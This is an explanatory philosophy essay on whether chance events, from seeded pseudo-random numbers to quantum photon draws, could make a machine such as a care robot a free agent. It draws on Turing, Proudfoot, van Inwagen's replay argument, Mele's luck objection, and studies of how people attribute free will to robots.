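# Randomness and Machine Choice: Can Quantum or Other Chance Events Make a Machine an Agent?

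## What would it mean for a machine to choose by chance?

Many machines act partly by chance, including game-playing programs, some robots and the language models behind chatbots, which all use random numbers to determine some of what they do. Some physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that chance could make such a machine free, because its behaviour would no longer follow from its design and its past. The usual reply is that a chance outcome is not a choice, since it does not come from anything the machine wants. Both sides borrow most of their vocabulary from a much older dispute about whether people choose freely if every event has a prior cause, and whether they would be any freer if some events had none.

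A care home has one robot and two residents, Ana and Ben, who press their call buttons at the same moment. The robot can go to only one of them first. Its software weighs their records (Ana has fallen twice this year, Ben mostly calls for company) and assigns a probability of 0.7 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben. Engineers call this kind of rule a stochastic policy, meaning that it gives the machine a probability for each possible action instead of naming one action. A single chance event, the draw, then turns these probabilities into one destination. The software takes a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the robot to Ana if the number is below 0.7, otherwise to Ben. Tonight the number is 0.22, so the robot goes to Ana.

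*Why Be Random?*, a philosophical paper on randomised action, gives one provable reason to build the care robot this way instead of sending it to Ana every time. A randomising device helps an agent with limited memory, even one that can work out the best action without effort. If the robot keeps no record of past visits, and the calls look the same each night, a fixed rule will send it to the same person each night. A random draw lets it divide its visits between the two people without remembering anything.

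### Where the draw comes from

Most software relies on pseudo-random numbers, which look random but which a fixed rule computes from a starting value, the seed. A toy rule fits on one line: multiply the last number by 21, add 7, and keep the last two digits, or

x(next) = (21x + 7) mod 100.

From a seed of 15 the rule gives 22, 69, 56, 83, 50, 57, and it produces every number from 0 to 99 before it repeats. If numbers below 70 mean Ana, she gets exactly seven visits in ten over the full cycle, and the first six calls go Ana, Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana. Anyone who has the rule and the seed can write out the whole schedule in advance. An engineer who logged the seed can rerun last Tuesday and get the same visits, which makes faults much easier to find. Ana and Ben, who have neither the rule nor the seed, see only a haphazard order. Someone who saw the numbers would soon notice a pattern, because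 the last digit goes up by seven each time (2, 9, 6, 3, 0, 7). Serious generators hide their patterns far better, but the seed still determines every number that follows.

A chip can also take its numbers from physical noise, such as the jitter that heat causes in a circuit's voltage. There is no seed to record, so no engineer can rerun the evening, but this doesn't show that the evening could have gone differently. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016) point out in *Free will is compatible with randomness* that a coin toss is in principle as predictable as the motion of the planets. Nobody can predict it in practice because tiny differences in the throw change the result and no one can measure the throw with infinite precision. If the chip's noise is like that, a being with complete knowledge of the circuit could predict every visit, though no actual person could. Some circuit noise is partly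 quantum in origin, and even that being might fail to predict its effects.

In a simple quantum version, a lamp sends a single photon, a particle of light, at a beam splitter, a partly reflecting mirror. This one lets a photon through with probability 0.7 and reflects it with probability 0.3. A detector behind the mirror stands for Ana, a detector to the side stands for Ben, and one of them clicks. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines which one. Even an observer who knew every fact about the lamp, the mirror and the robot could do no better than predict Ana each time, and would be wrong about three times in ten. Such chance events can also have large-scale effects. *A Chance for Attributable Agency* (Briegel and Müller, 2015) mentions online casinos that advertise their use of quantum randomness, where a photon's path can influence which cards a player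 gets and therefore the player's bank balance.

The claim that nobody could predict the click at Ana and Ben's mirror rests on the standard reading of quantum mechanics. In *Free Will and Randomness*, Calude and Poznanović (2014) rely on a strengthened form of the Kochen–Specker theorem, a result about which quantum quantities can have definite values before anyone measures them. Given some assumptions about how such values would behave, the theorem implies that no agent can do better than guess the outcomes of certain measurements. But it applies only to systems with at least three distinguishable states, and a photon with two ways out of a mirror has only two. Calude and Poznanović also note that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are fully deterministic, and on those the photon was always going to take the path it took. Whether the difference between a seed and a photon matters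 for choice is a separate question.

### Indeterminism, randomness, unpredictability and freedom

Randomness, indeterminism, unpredictability and freedom are different, and much confusion about machines comes from treating them as one. Someone who confuses them might argue that because the robot's visit was random, nothing determined it, so nobody could have predicted it, and it was therefore free.

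Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Indeterminism is the view that more than one future is possible from at least some states. Both are claims about the world itself rather than about what anyone knows of it.

The word "randomness" has two senses. In the process sense, an event is random if a chancy process produced it. In the product sense, a series of outcomes is random if it is haphazard and shows no pattern. Calude and colleagues prefer the product sense, partly because it has a well-developed mathematical theory and the process sense has none. Using this sense, they argue that neither randomness nor indeterminism implies the other. Coin tosses and seeded software produce weak randomness without indeterminism. A more striking example is the number Omega, the probability that a certain kind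 of universal computer will ever stop when it runs a program generated by coin flips. The computer's design fixes every digit of Omega, yet no algorithm can compute the whole sequence, and the digits pass every test in a standard mathematical definition of randomness.

Conversely, Calude and colleagues point to computing machines that work non-deterministically without using any randomness. They add that we cannot infer from a lack of causes what pattern the outcomes will make. Even if the care robot's photon really is undetermined, the robot will go to Ana every time in about 3 of every 100 runs of ten visits (0.7 to the tenth power is 0.028). A resident who saw only one of those runs would think the robot was deterministic.

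They also hold that "true" randomness is an empty notion, because every sequence of zeros and ones contains some correlations and randomness comes only in degrees. That seems right for the product sense, and it usefully warns against talk of "pure chance". But it doesn't resolve all of the worry about machines. The product sense applies to a long record of visits, while the question of whether the robot chose to go to Ana concerns a single visit, which has no meaningful pattern. Those who say that a chance outcome is not a choice usually have the process sense in mind.

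Unpredictability is also different, because it is always relative to somebody. Ana can't predict the seeded schedule, but the engineer can. A chess program with no random element can surprise its programmers on every move, even though its moves are highly patterned. So the fact that nobody could predict an event doesn't show that nothing determined it. This inference fails most often with the complicated machines that tempt people to make it.

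Calude and colleagues define freedom by two conditions. The agent must have at least two options that are each possible for it in the situation, and it must have full control over which one it takes. They do not claim that this is the only or the best definition. It is useful here because it separates two things a random draw might supply, and a draw is much better at supplying possible options than control.

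### Agency, alternatives and control

Both conditions presuppose an agent. Calude and colleagues define an agent as anything that can make a choice in some context, and by choice they mean only the ability to pick an item from a set. The robot meets this definition, but so would many other things. Their extreme and contentious example is a particle that "chooses" its location when a physicist looks for it. Briegel and Müller use a stronger notion, attributable agency, which requires that we can rightly attribute an event to the agent itself. It is not enough that the agent's body played a part in causing the event. If the cat knocks a book off the table, the fall is due to the cat, but not if somebody pushes the cat against the book, even though the cat's body moves the book in both cases. The dispute over whether the robot chose Ana is about agency in this stronger sense.

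Alternative possibilities are two or more courses of action that are each open to an agent at the time of acting. A general ability is not enough, since someone who can scuba dive cannot do so in the middle of a desert, and a robot that can drive to Ben's room cannot go in tonight if Ben has locked his door. When both doors are open, whether the robot has alternatives on a strict reading depends on the source of the random draw. If the robot uses a seeded generator, the contents of its memory when the buttons are pressed already determine where it will go. If it uses a photon, on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, both rooms remain possible destinations until a detector clicks. Many philosophers would say the strict reading is too demanding, and that it is enough if the robot would have gone to Ben had his call been more urgent.

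An agent has control when what it does depends on its own aims, beliefs or reasons. Letting the robot's records and weights stand in for its reasons is a large assumption, but we can grant it for now. Deleting Ana's two falls from the record changes the weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each. If the random number is 0.22, the robot still goes to Ana. If it is 0.6, the robot goes to Ben instead of Ana. So the record has some influence on where the robot goes. But with the record and weights fixed, the robot goes to Ana if the number is 0.22 and to Ben if it is 0.83, and nothing in its reasons, even in this loose sense, explains the difference.

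Calude and colleagues make the same point about people, who can intentionally flip a coin but cannot intentionally get heads. One way to press the point is the replay argument, in which the same evening is rerun many times, with Ana first on some runs and Ben first on others. A draw from the photon seems to give the robot alternative possibilities without giving it control over which of them happens. Calude and Poznanović say the same about quantum indeterminism in general. They hold that it meets the first condition of freedom, alternative possibilities, but leaves the second, control, as a problem, which they think can be solved.

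With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, most people would be willing to say that the robot went to Ana because of her falls, but hardly anyone would with weights of 0.5 each. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fall in between, and it is not obvious how much the choice must depend on reasons for us to say this.

### Picking and choosing

Sometimes an agent has no reason to prefer one option to another, and then nobody expects reasons to settle the matter. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their paper *Picking and Choosing* (1977). By their definition, we choose when what we take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the options, and we pick when we have no such differences (quoted in Sunstein, *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*).

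*Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) gives the example of a bowl of apparently identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You take one, but you have no reason for taking it rather than its neighbour. Ullmann-Margalit cites Leibniz, who held that we cannot choose between absolutely indifferent things because a choice must have a reason. She also warns that picking is not always trivial. A case counts as picking when the preferences are symmetrical, however much is at stake. If Ana and Ben had both fallen, and nothing on record distinguished their calls, the robot would have to pick, and one of them would have to wait on the floor.

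Reasons can also fail to settle a choice between options that are not alike. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases in which the agent has reasons for each option, but comparing them doesn't determine which to choose. The choice between Ana's pain and Ben's panic might be such a case.

Picking also differs from tossing a coin. *The Concept of Picking* describes the agent who picks as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, and distinguishes this from a formal lottery. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, likewise lists picking, randomising, deferring and judging as separate things an agent can do when reasons don't single out an option. On that scheme, the robot's draw is randomising, while reaching into the candy bowl is picking.

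The robot with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't fit comfortably into either picking or choosing, as Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defined them in 1977. If its records give it reason to prefer going to Ana tonight, choosing would send it to Ana every time, and the three visits in ten to Ben go against its own ranking. If it has no such reason, the situation calls for picking, and it is hard to see why Ana should have a weight of 0.7. The weights could instead reflect a preference about the policy rather than the individual visit. Someone could sensibly want Ana to come first more often and Ben to come first sometimes, choose the weights accordingly, and leave each night to the draw, but in this example the engineer has that preference, not the robot.

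### Three positions on free will

Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists usually judge whether an action is free by how it comes about, for instance by whether it results from the agent's own reasons, and do not require that more than one future be possible.

In the free will debate, libertarianism is the view that free choice exists and requires indeterminism. Libertarians therefore have to explain how an act can be the agent's own if nothing settled in advance that it would happen.

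Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has free will. Some sceptics deny free will because they accept determinism, and Information Philosopher's *Free Will* calls them "hard" determinists. Others think indeterminism wouldn't give anyone free will either.

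## Why has unpredictable behaviour been taken for free will?

Ancient writers credit Epicurus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth and third centuries BC, with the idea that atoms occasionally swerve without a cause. His Roman follower Lucretius used the swerve to explain how living things can act freely. Quantum mechanics revived the idea in the 1920s. In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that physics was no longer committed to deterministic laws, and that science "thereby withdraws its moral opposition to freewill". According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, Eddington's book went through five printings in two years, churchmen praised it, and the Home Secretary spoke publicly about what the new physics meant for free will.

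Eddington knew that withdrawing an objection to free will does not explain it. He thought that a mind subject to uncaused impulses would offend "our feeling of the dignity of the mind". In his account, the mind decides what certain atoms in the brain will do, and it has to influence large groups of atoms at once. He admitted that this brought in "some degree of supernaturalism". Quantum physics, as he saw it, left a gap in the physical causes, and a mind filled it. A machine with a quantum chip would have the same gap, but his account gives no reason to expect a mind there.

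Alan Turing, who later laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer, borrowed Eddington's book from his school library for a total of nearly three months in 1929 and 1930. In "Nature of Spirit", an unpublished essay of uncertain date, he described a will that determines what the atoms do in a small part of the brain, while the rest of the body amplifies the effect. His later papers don't rely on such a will, and when he wrote about machines he discussed dice instead.

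### Turing's random machines

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing discussed "partially random" machines, in which a dice thrower or an electronic equivalent makes some of the choices. He also described "apparently partially random" machines, which are strictly determined but appear to involve chance. His example was a machine whose choices are set by the digits of π instead of by dice.

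The care robot could also use the digits of π to choose whom to visit first, with 0 to 6 meaning Ana and 7 to 9 meaning Ben. The digits after the decimal point begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3, so the robot goes to Ana first on nine of the first ten evenings and then to Ben first on the next four. By the fourteenth evening Ben might well think that the robot had changed its mind about him, even though π, like a seed, had fixed every visit in advance.

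Turing (1950) returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the "digital computer with a random element", which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. People sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, he wrote, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He didn't explain why, but the next sentence may be a clue. There he points out that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since making its choices depend on the digits of π produces much the same effect. If free will depended on having a real die, nobody could tell by watching which machines were free.

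Later in the same paper he described a short program he had written for the computer at Manchester, which answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. The replies were unpredictable without any randomness because users could not work out the rule that produced them.

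Turing recommended random elements for reasons unrelated to freedom, one of which was disguise. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what value a differential analyser, a type of analogue calculating machine, will give for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing 3.14, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

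Another reason was that randomness can help a machine search for a solution. Turing's example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can work upwards from 51, or it can try numbers at random without having to keep track of what it has already tried. This example favours the systematic search, which reaches the only answer, 81, on its 31st try, while a random search that allows repeats needs 149 tries on average. His point holds better for problems with many solutions, where a systematic search may have to go through a long stretch that contains none. He thought learning was such a problem, because many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher, and he noted that evolution also searches at random.

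In about 1951 Turing proposed giving each learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to consult when it made choices, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. The experimenter could also fake some of the entries. Suppose that faking ten choices made one machine turn out especially well. About one in 1,024 (2 to the tenth power) machines with unaltered tapes would make the same ten choices by chance, and Turing expected such a machine to develop just as well. It is hard to see why it would deserve more credit for those ten choices than the machine with the faked tape.

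### Why true randomness was not necessary

In a 1951 radio broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He suggested two ways to resolve this conflict. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it, in which case even an excellent imitation by a machine would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between these. In either case, he said, a machine that imitates a brain "must appear to behave as if it had free will", and one way to achieve this would be to make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at unpredictable moments.

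He then added that this was "not really even necessary", because it is easy to design machines that seem random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. As the word "appear" shows, he wanted only to reproduce an appearance, and the digits of π can do that as well as radium can.

Real randomness was a bigger threat to another part of his argument. Turing believed that a large enough computer with the right program could imitate any machine whose behaviour could in principle be predicted by calculation, and he thought brains might be such machines. He acknowledged Eddington's claim that quantum indeterminacy rules out such predictions even in theory. If Eddington was right, no computer could calculate what a particular person will do next. But it could still do the sort of thing a person would do, just as the computer with its five values of π gives the sort of answer the differential analyser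 would give.

Turing said in the broadcast that a random element would not solve the main problem of getting a machine to think, and he seems to have been more interested in another kind of surprise. Programmers often don't foresee the consequences of their own orders, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something". A programmer with enough time and patience could have predicted what the program would do, whereas nobody can predict a throw of dice. Turing admitted in 1950 that machines often surprised him simply because he did his own calculations in a hurry. He also suggested in that paper that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the complete discipline of ordinary computation, but not so far as to become random.

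### Was Turing an indeterminist?

According to Proudfoot, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the physicist Seth Lloyd read Turing as saying that the mind is indeterministic, or at least unpredictable, and that this solves the problem of free will. Turing's early essay and his mention of a supply of radium give their reading some support. Proudfoot rejects it, mainly because Turing declined to describe a machine with dice as free and thought a deterministic machine would do just as well. She adds that a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel might have stopped elsewhere, which doesn't mean the machine could voluntarily have done something else.

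Her alternative starts from a 1948 passage in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept. He meant that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. One person might see intelligence in a machine where another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is the usual example. On one common view, for a tomato to be red is for it to look red to normal people in normal light.

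Proudfoot proposes that Turing thought of free will in the same way: something has free will if and only if it appears to have free will to normal observers in normal conditions. Turing's remarks suggest that the normal observer of a machine might be a schoolmaster. He wanted a competent schoolmaster to educate his learning machines over a long period, gradually letting them make more of their own choices, but to be forbidden detailed knowledge of how they worked. If such a teacher comes to see the machine as making its own decisions, then on this view it does, whether or not physics determines its behaviour. Proudfoot calls this a new form of compatibilism. She denies that it makes free will an illusion, since there can be a fact about how things appear to normal observers, just as there is a fact about which tomatoes are red.

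Jack Copeland, another Turing scholar, interprets the broadcast more modestly. He thinks the deterministic machine in it only imitates a partially random brain and its appearance of free will is a sham, although it may still be reasonable to call the machine a brain. Proudfoot replies that Turing was willing to say that a machine had "originated" something, which is more than saying that it gave a good imitation. Her point about the text is fair, but the 1948 passage concerns intelligence. Proudfoot herself extends it to free will, and Turing never says outright that free will is an emotional concept.

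The comparison with colour also has a weakness. A physicist who knows that the particles in a tomato have no colour still sees a red tomato. But Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we stop regarding what it does as thinking. If the same is true of free will, Ana might see a free robot and the engineer with the seed might not, and defenders of the theory have to explain why Ana's ignorance makes her the better judge. Ruling out the engineer as an abnormal observer looks arbitrary, since he knows everything Ana knows and more.

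### What observers respond to

Proudfoot holds that how people respond to machines is part of what makes a machine free. Even if she is wrong, these responses may still explain why so many people have taken chance for freedom. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) tested the link between randomness and perceived freedom in two experiments. In one, participants prompted to perform a random sequence of actions felt that they had chosen their actions more freely than those prompted to perform a fixed sequence. In the other, participants watched animated agents and judged that agents with random sequences of actions acted more freely, even when most of the randomness came from the agents' surroundings.

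The result about surroundings is the more informative of the two. If the care robot always goes to whoever called first, and Ana and Ben press their buttons at haphazard times, its route will look haphazard even though it follows a simple fixed rule. An observer who sees freedom in that route is crediting the robot with unpredictability that came from Ana and Ben.

Psychologists have sometimes used ratings of unpredictability to measure belief in free will. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, describe an experiment by Pronin and Kugler in which US students rated their own decisions and life events as less predictable than those of people close to them. Pronin and Kugler took this to mean that people believe they have more free will than others. But someone may find her own life hard to predict just because she knows more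 about what could go wrong in it. Whether or not other groups give similar ratings, treating the ratings as beliefs about free will assumes that people equate unpredictability with free will.

In *Beyond the Courtroom*, Machery, Kneer and colleagues argue that people often see free will directly instead of inferring it. They built on a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle. Most viewers described the shapes as having desires and intentions. This impression depends largely on three features of the movement: the shape changes course without anything touching it, it stops and speeds up, and it responds to things around it. A random device controlling the shape could produce the changes of course and speed, but it could not make the shape respond to its surroundings.

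Machery and colleagues showed 782 people one of four 12-second animations, in which a mouse tries to open a door to reach some cheese. A marble comes in and either opens the door or blocks it. In two of the animations the marble rolls as a real marble would, and in the other two it moves by itself, stops and starts, and interacts with the mouse. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether the marble seemed to act of its own free will and whether it seemed to control its movements. They gave the self-moving marble much higher ratings. How the marble moved accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the design. Whether it helped or hindered the mouse made only a small difference.

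People also judged the self-moving marble's path to be less determined, but this judgement did not significantly explain why they saw the marble as free. Most of the effect was explained by the beliefs and desires that the marble seemed to have. So viewers probably did not reason that the marble was free because nothing determined its path. But the self-moving marble was both hard to predict and apparently purposeful, so the experiment can't show how much each quality contributed. A marble that moved at random and ignored the mouse would have helped to separate them, but none of the four films included one.

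Researchers can describe humans and robots that behave identically and test whether people's beliefs about what is inside them affect judgements of free will. At Georgia State University, 324 undergraduates read about either humans or future robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In some versions the robots had learned from experience, and in others their makers had programmed in everything they needed. One character stands in a supermarket aisle for a minute, holding two boxes of cereal, and then puts one back. The students rated free will on eight statements, such as that the robots can make choices and that what they do is up to them. They credited the robots with much less free will than humans who did exactly the same things, and their ratings of the robots averaged near the middle of the scale. Whether the robots had learned or were fully programmed made no detectable difference,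 which counts against the expectation that people will follow Turing in giving learning machines more credit.

A second experiment told 278 students either that the robots had real conscious experiences or that they only appeared to have them. Students who were told the robots were conscious attributed slightly more free will to them, but the result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and they did not hold the robots any more morally responsible. The difference was linked to whether students thought the robots could feel emotions such as fear, guilt or pride, but not to whether they thought the robots could experience sounds or smells. The experimenters' explanation is that people see an agent as free when things can matter to it. This fits the results but needs further testing, because the effect was small and the participants were all students. None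 of the robots acted by chance, so the experiments can't show whether a quantum chip would have raised or lowered the ratings.

In an online questionnaire, 25 people in Spain were more willing to say that a human driver acted freely than that a self-driving car did, but the sample is too small to tell us much. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of people in another survey thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. This doesn't contradict the first result, because consciousness is not the same as free will.

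What people hear about a machine can also change what they attribute to it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and Chen and colleagues found the same effect nine months later with 604 people. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) found that framing also matters for robots. People who watched a robot that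 did not look human felt vicarious agency, a sense of agency for somebody else's action, if they saw the robot as a social actor but not if they saw it as an object.

### Why the attribution could still be wrong

All the groups in Chen and colleagues' experiment were judging the same kind of system, a language model. A five-minute video changed the ratings without changing the systems, so the groups' average ratings cannot all be accurate, and the experiment doesn't show which is closest. The marble is an even clearer case, because it is a drawing in a film and takes exactly the same path every time somebody plays the file. Machery and colleagues asked only how the marble *seemed*, and a person can truthfully say that a marble seems to act freely while knowing that it doesn't.

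People could also make the opposite mistake and deny free will to a machine that has it. The Georgia State students attributed less free will to robots than to humans for identical behaviour. They may have had good reason to, if free will depends on feelings that robots lack, or they may have been prejudiced against machines. To find out which, we would need to know what free will requires, and the ratings are only evidence of what the students thought it requires.

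Turing made a similar point at the start of his 1950 paper, where he called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". In Proudfoot's theory, whether a machine is free does depend partly on observers' judgements, but only those of the right observers in the right conditions. Her model observer is a teacher who has trained a machine for a long time and still doesn't know how it works. None of these experiments tested anyone like that.

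## Why would a random outcome not count as a choice?

The main argument that the care robot did not choose Ana is a dilemma. Either something determined the visit in advance or nothing did, and Briegel and Müller point out that there is no third possibility. If the past and the laws of nature determined the visit, it was already settled when the factory built the robot, and the robot only carried it out. If nothing determined it, the robot could have gone to Ben with everything about it exactly the same, so its visit to Ana looks like chance.

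The philosopher Peter van Inwagen named both halves of the dilemma. He calls the first the consequence argument, which matters most for machines that use no randomness. He calls the second the *Mind* argument because the journal *Mind* often published versions of it. He describes it as identifying indeterminism with chance and then arguing that a chance act "cannot be under the control of its alleged agent" (quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, 2012). Masi's *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism* (2024) calls the two halves together the "standard argument against free will".

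Many sceptics about free will accept both that determinism rules it out and that indeterminism does too. Compatibilists reject the first claim, and some of them use the second to argue that free will requires determinism. Libertarians have to reject the second claim, as does anyone who thinks a random quantum event could make a robot free.

Combining determined and chance events doesn't obviously help. The robot's records and software determine the weight of each possible visit, and the photon then settles which one the robot makes. If neither kind of event is up to the robot, it is hard to see why one followed by the other would be.

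### Replaying the same evening

Van Inwagen is himself a libertarian. In *Metaphysics* (2009), he explains that people have free will if more than one future is sometimes open to them. But in 2000 he published the replay argument, a version of the *Mind* argument that he did not know how to answer. In his example, a woman called Alice is deciding whether to lie. The care robot suits the argument even better because its probabilities are known.

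Suppose the robot uses the photon and nothing determines which detector clicks. At nine o'clock Ana and Ben press their buttons, and the robot goes to Ana. God then returns the universe to its exact state at nine o'clock and lets events run again, repeating this 1,000 times.

Each replay has a 0.7 probability of sending the robot to Ana, so the expected result of 1,000 replays is 700 visits to Ana and 300 to Ben. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 14.5, so the number of visits to Ana will be between 672 and 728 about 95% of the time. The proportion varies less with more replays, and after 10,000 it will almost certainly be between 0.68 and 0.72.

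The robot is exactly the same at nine o'clock in every replay, so nothing about it at that moment explains why it went to Ana in one replay and to Ben in another.

Now God is about to start replay 1,001. Someone who has watched all the others can say that it has a 0.7 chance of ending with Ana, but it seems they can say nothing more, so the outcome will be a matter of chance. Replay 1,001 starts from the same state as the original evening, and replaying the evening later can't have made the original chancy. It was therefore already a matter of chance that the robot went to Ana the first time. Van Inwagen asks how anyone could determine the outcome of a process like that. If nobody could, the outcome was not up to the robot.

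The argument doesn't apply to a robot with a seeded generator, which would go to Ana in all 1,000 replays. That robot faces the other half of the dilemma, because its outcome is determined.

People can dispute whether anything like a random draw takes place in the human brain. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that this doesn't help libertarians much, because they cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined acts they call free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would call free. He has to argue for that comparison with people, but the robot's visits are openly randomised by design, and an engineer can point to the part that randomises them.

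### Luck and the missing explanation

The luck objection leads to a similar conclusion without counting anything. Alfred Mele, who has done the most to develop it, imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants to create beings with libertarian free will. Suppose one of them judges it best to do something and decides to do it. Since nothing determines his decision, there is another possible world with the same laws and the same past up to that moment in which he makes the same judgement but decides not to do it. Nothing in the two worlds explains why he decides differently. Diana suspects that the difference is just luck, and that he has worse luck in the second world.

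Mele's version needs only two evenings, one when the robot goes to Ana and one when it goes to Ben, and neither visit has to have a probability. He also claims less for it than many readers have supposed. Kearns and Mele write that he presented an apparent problem, encouraged libertarians to solve it, and developed his own solution, but never argued that libertarianism is false.

These cases lack a contrastive explanation, which is an explanation of why one thing happened rather than a specified other thing. Briegel and Müller give the example of someone who likes both vanilla and chocolate ice cream and takes vanilla, though nothing determines the choice. Liking vanilla explains why he took it, but not why he took it rather than chocolate, which he also likes. Similarly, Ana's falls explain why the robot went to her, but not why it went to her rather than to Ben, because the falls were also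 on record on the evenings when it went to Ben.

The robot differs from Mele's man in that its destination has a contrastive explanation. It went to Ana rather than Ben because the detector behind the mirror clicked and the one to the side did not. But this explanation doesn't involve anything the robot wants or believes, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing further explains why that detector clicked. The robot's destination is still a matter of luck, even though we can identify exactly where the luck came in.

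### Wants and the die

David Hume and R. E. Hobart thought that chance events lack the right connection to the person who acts. Hume held that we can praise or blame people only for actions that come from something lasting in them, such as their character or motives. He thought that causes necessitate their effects, so liberty without necessity would have no causes and would be "the very same thing with chance". Hobart argued in *Mind* in 1934 that an uncaused act of will would be no more a person's own than one that a demon had put into his mind.

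Neven, Read and Rees (2021), who are otherwise hopeful about quantum machines, give a more recent example in *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* A child loves vanilla ice cream and picks it every time. An observer could predict her choice perfectly, but she could reply that she is doing what she prefers and doesn't care who can predict it. If the roll of a die decides her flavour instead, an observer can give only probabilities. Yet "here we would not speak of agency", they write, because the child no longer gets to choose the flavour she prefers.

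If there are six flavours, the die will give her vanilla about one time in six. She then gets what she wants, but she still hasn't chosen it. So when the robot goes to the resident it ranks higher, that alone doesn't show that it chose to go there. Its ranking must also have made some difference to where it went.

Whether the robot's wants make a difference depends on its design. This example assumes that it has wants, at least in the thin sense of a stored ranking that guides what it does, and that one evening Ben reports chest pain and the ranking reverses. In the first design, the weight for Ana stays at 0.7 whatever the ranking, so over 1,000 such evenings the robot would still go to Ana first about 700 times. Its wants would have no effect on whom it visits first, just as the child's love of vanilla has no effect once the outcome depends on the die.

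In the second design, the weight for Ana falls from 0.7 to 0.1 when the ranking reverses, so over 1,000 evenings she would get about 100 first visits instead of 700. The robot's wants therefore affect what it does. They can even affect a particular visit, much as deleting Ana's falls could, if the robot draws a number and that number stays the same when its wants change. Any number from 0.1 up to 0.7, which comes up on about six evenings in ten, sends the robot to whichever resident it ranks higher. The original evening's number, 0.22, is in that range, so the robot would have gone to Ben if it had wanted that more.

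That is a real kind of control, and a compatibilist would recognise it, but it is less clear that a robot with a beam splitter has it. Changing that robot's ranking would change its mirror from one that lets 70 per cent of photons through to one that lets 10 per cent through. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, there is no hidden number to hold fixed, and probably no fact about where the same photon would have gone with the other mirror, so we can say only that the ranking changed the odds.

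The robot's wants don't explain the draw in either version. They set the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, but the robot still leaves Ben with his chest pain on about one evening in ten, and nothing it wants explains why this happens on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. The engineer could reduce the 0.1 to 0.01, and then to zero. Each reduction would make the robot's visits follow its wants more closely, and at zero there would be no chance left. So any control the robot has over a single visit seems to come from its wants setting the weights, while the draw only weakens the connection between its wants and the visit. A defender of free will by chance has to show either that this is wrong or that the draw contributes something else.

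### Reasons that cause without determining

One reply is that Hume and Hobart wrongly assumed that an undetermined act has no cause. Some libertarians would not mind if that were true, because their accounts don't require a free act to have any cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*). Most give a different answer, which owes a lot to a 1971 lecture in which Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a cause doesn't have to make its effect inevitable. In one of her examples, somebody connects a bomb to a Geiger counter and puts the counter near radioactive material. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if the bomb does go off, there is no doubt about what caused the explosion.

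A reason could cause a choice without guaranteeing it. A thief who is tempted to rob a church poor box remembers promising his dying mother that he would live a good life, and he leaves the money alone. The promise can be what stopped him even if he might still have stolen the money. McCall and Lowe likewise reject the claim that an act must either have a sufficient cause or happen by sheer luck. They think deliberation allows a third possibility.

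This seems to be a good answer to Hobart, and a machine can meet its condition. In the second design, Ana's falls raise her weight and so help to cause the visit, even though they don't guarantee it. The first design fails because nothing the robot wants affects the 0.7. But Mele can accept all of this. He agrees that the thief had a reason for leaving the money, but he asks why the thief left it *rather than* stealing it, given that he also had reasons to steal.

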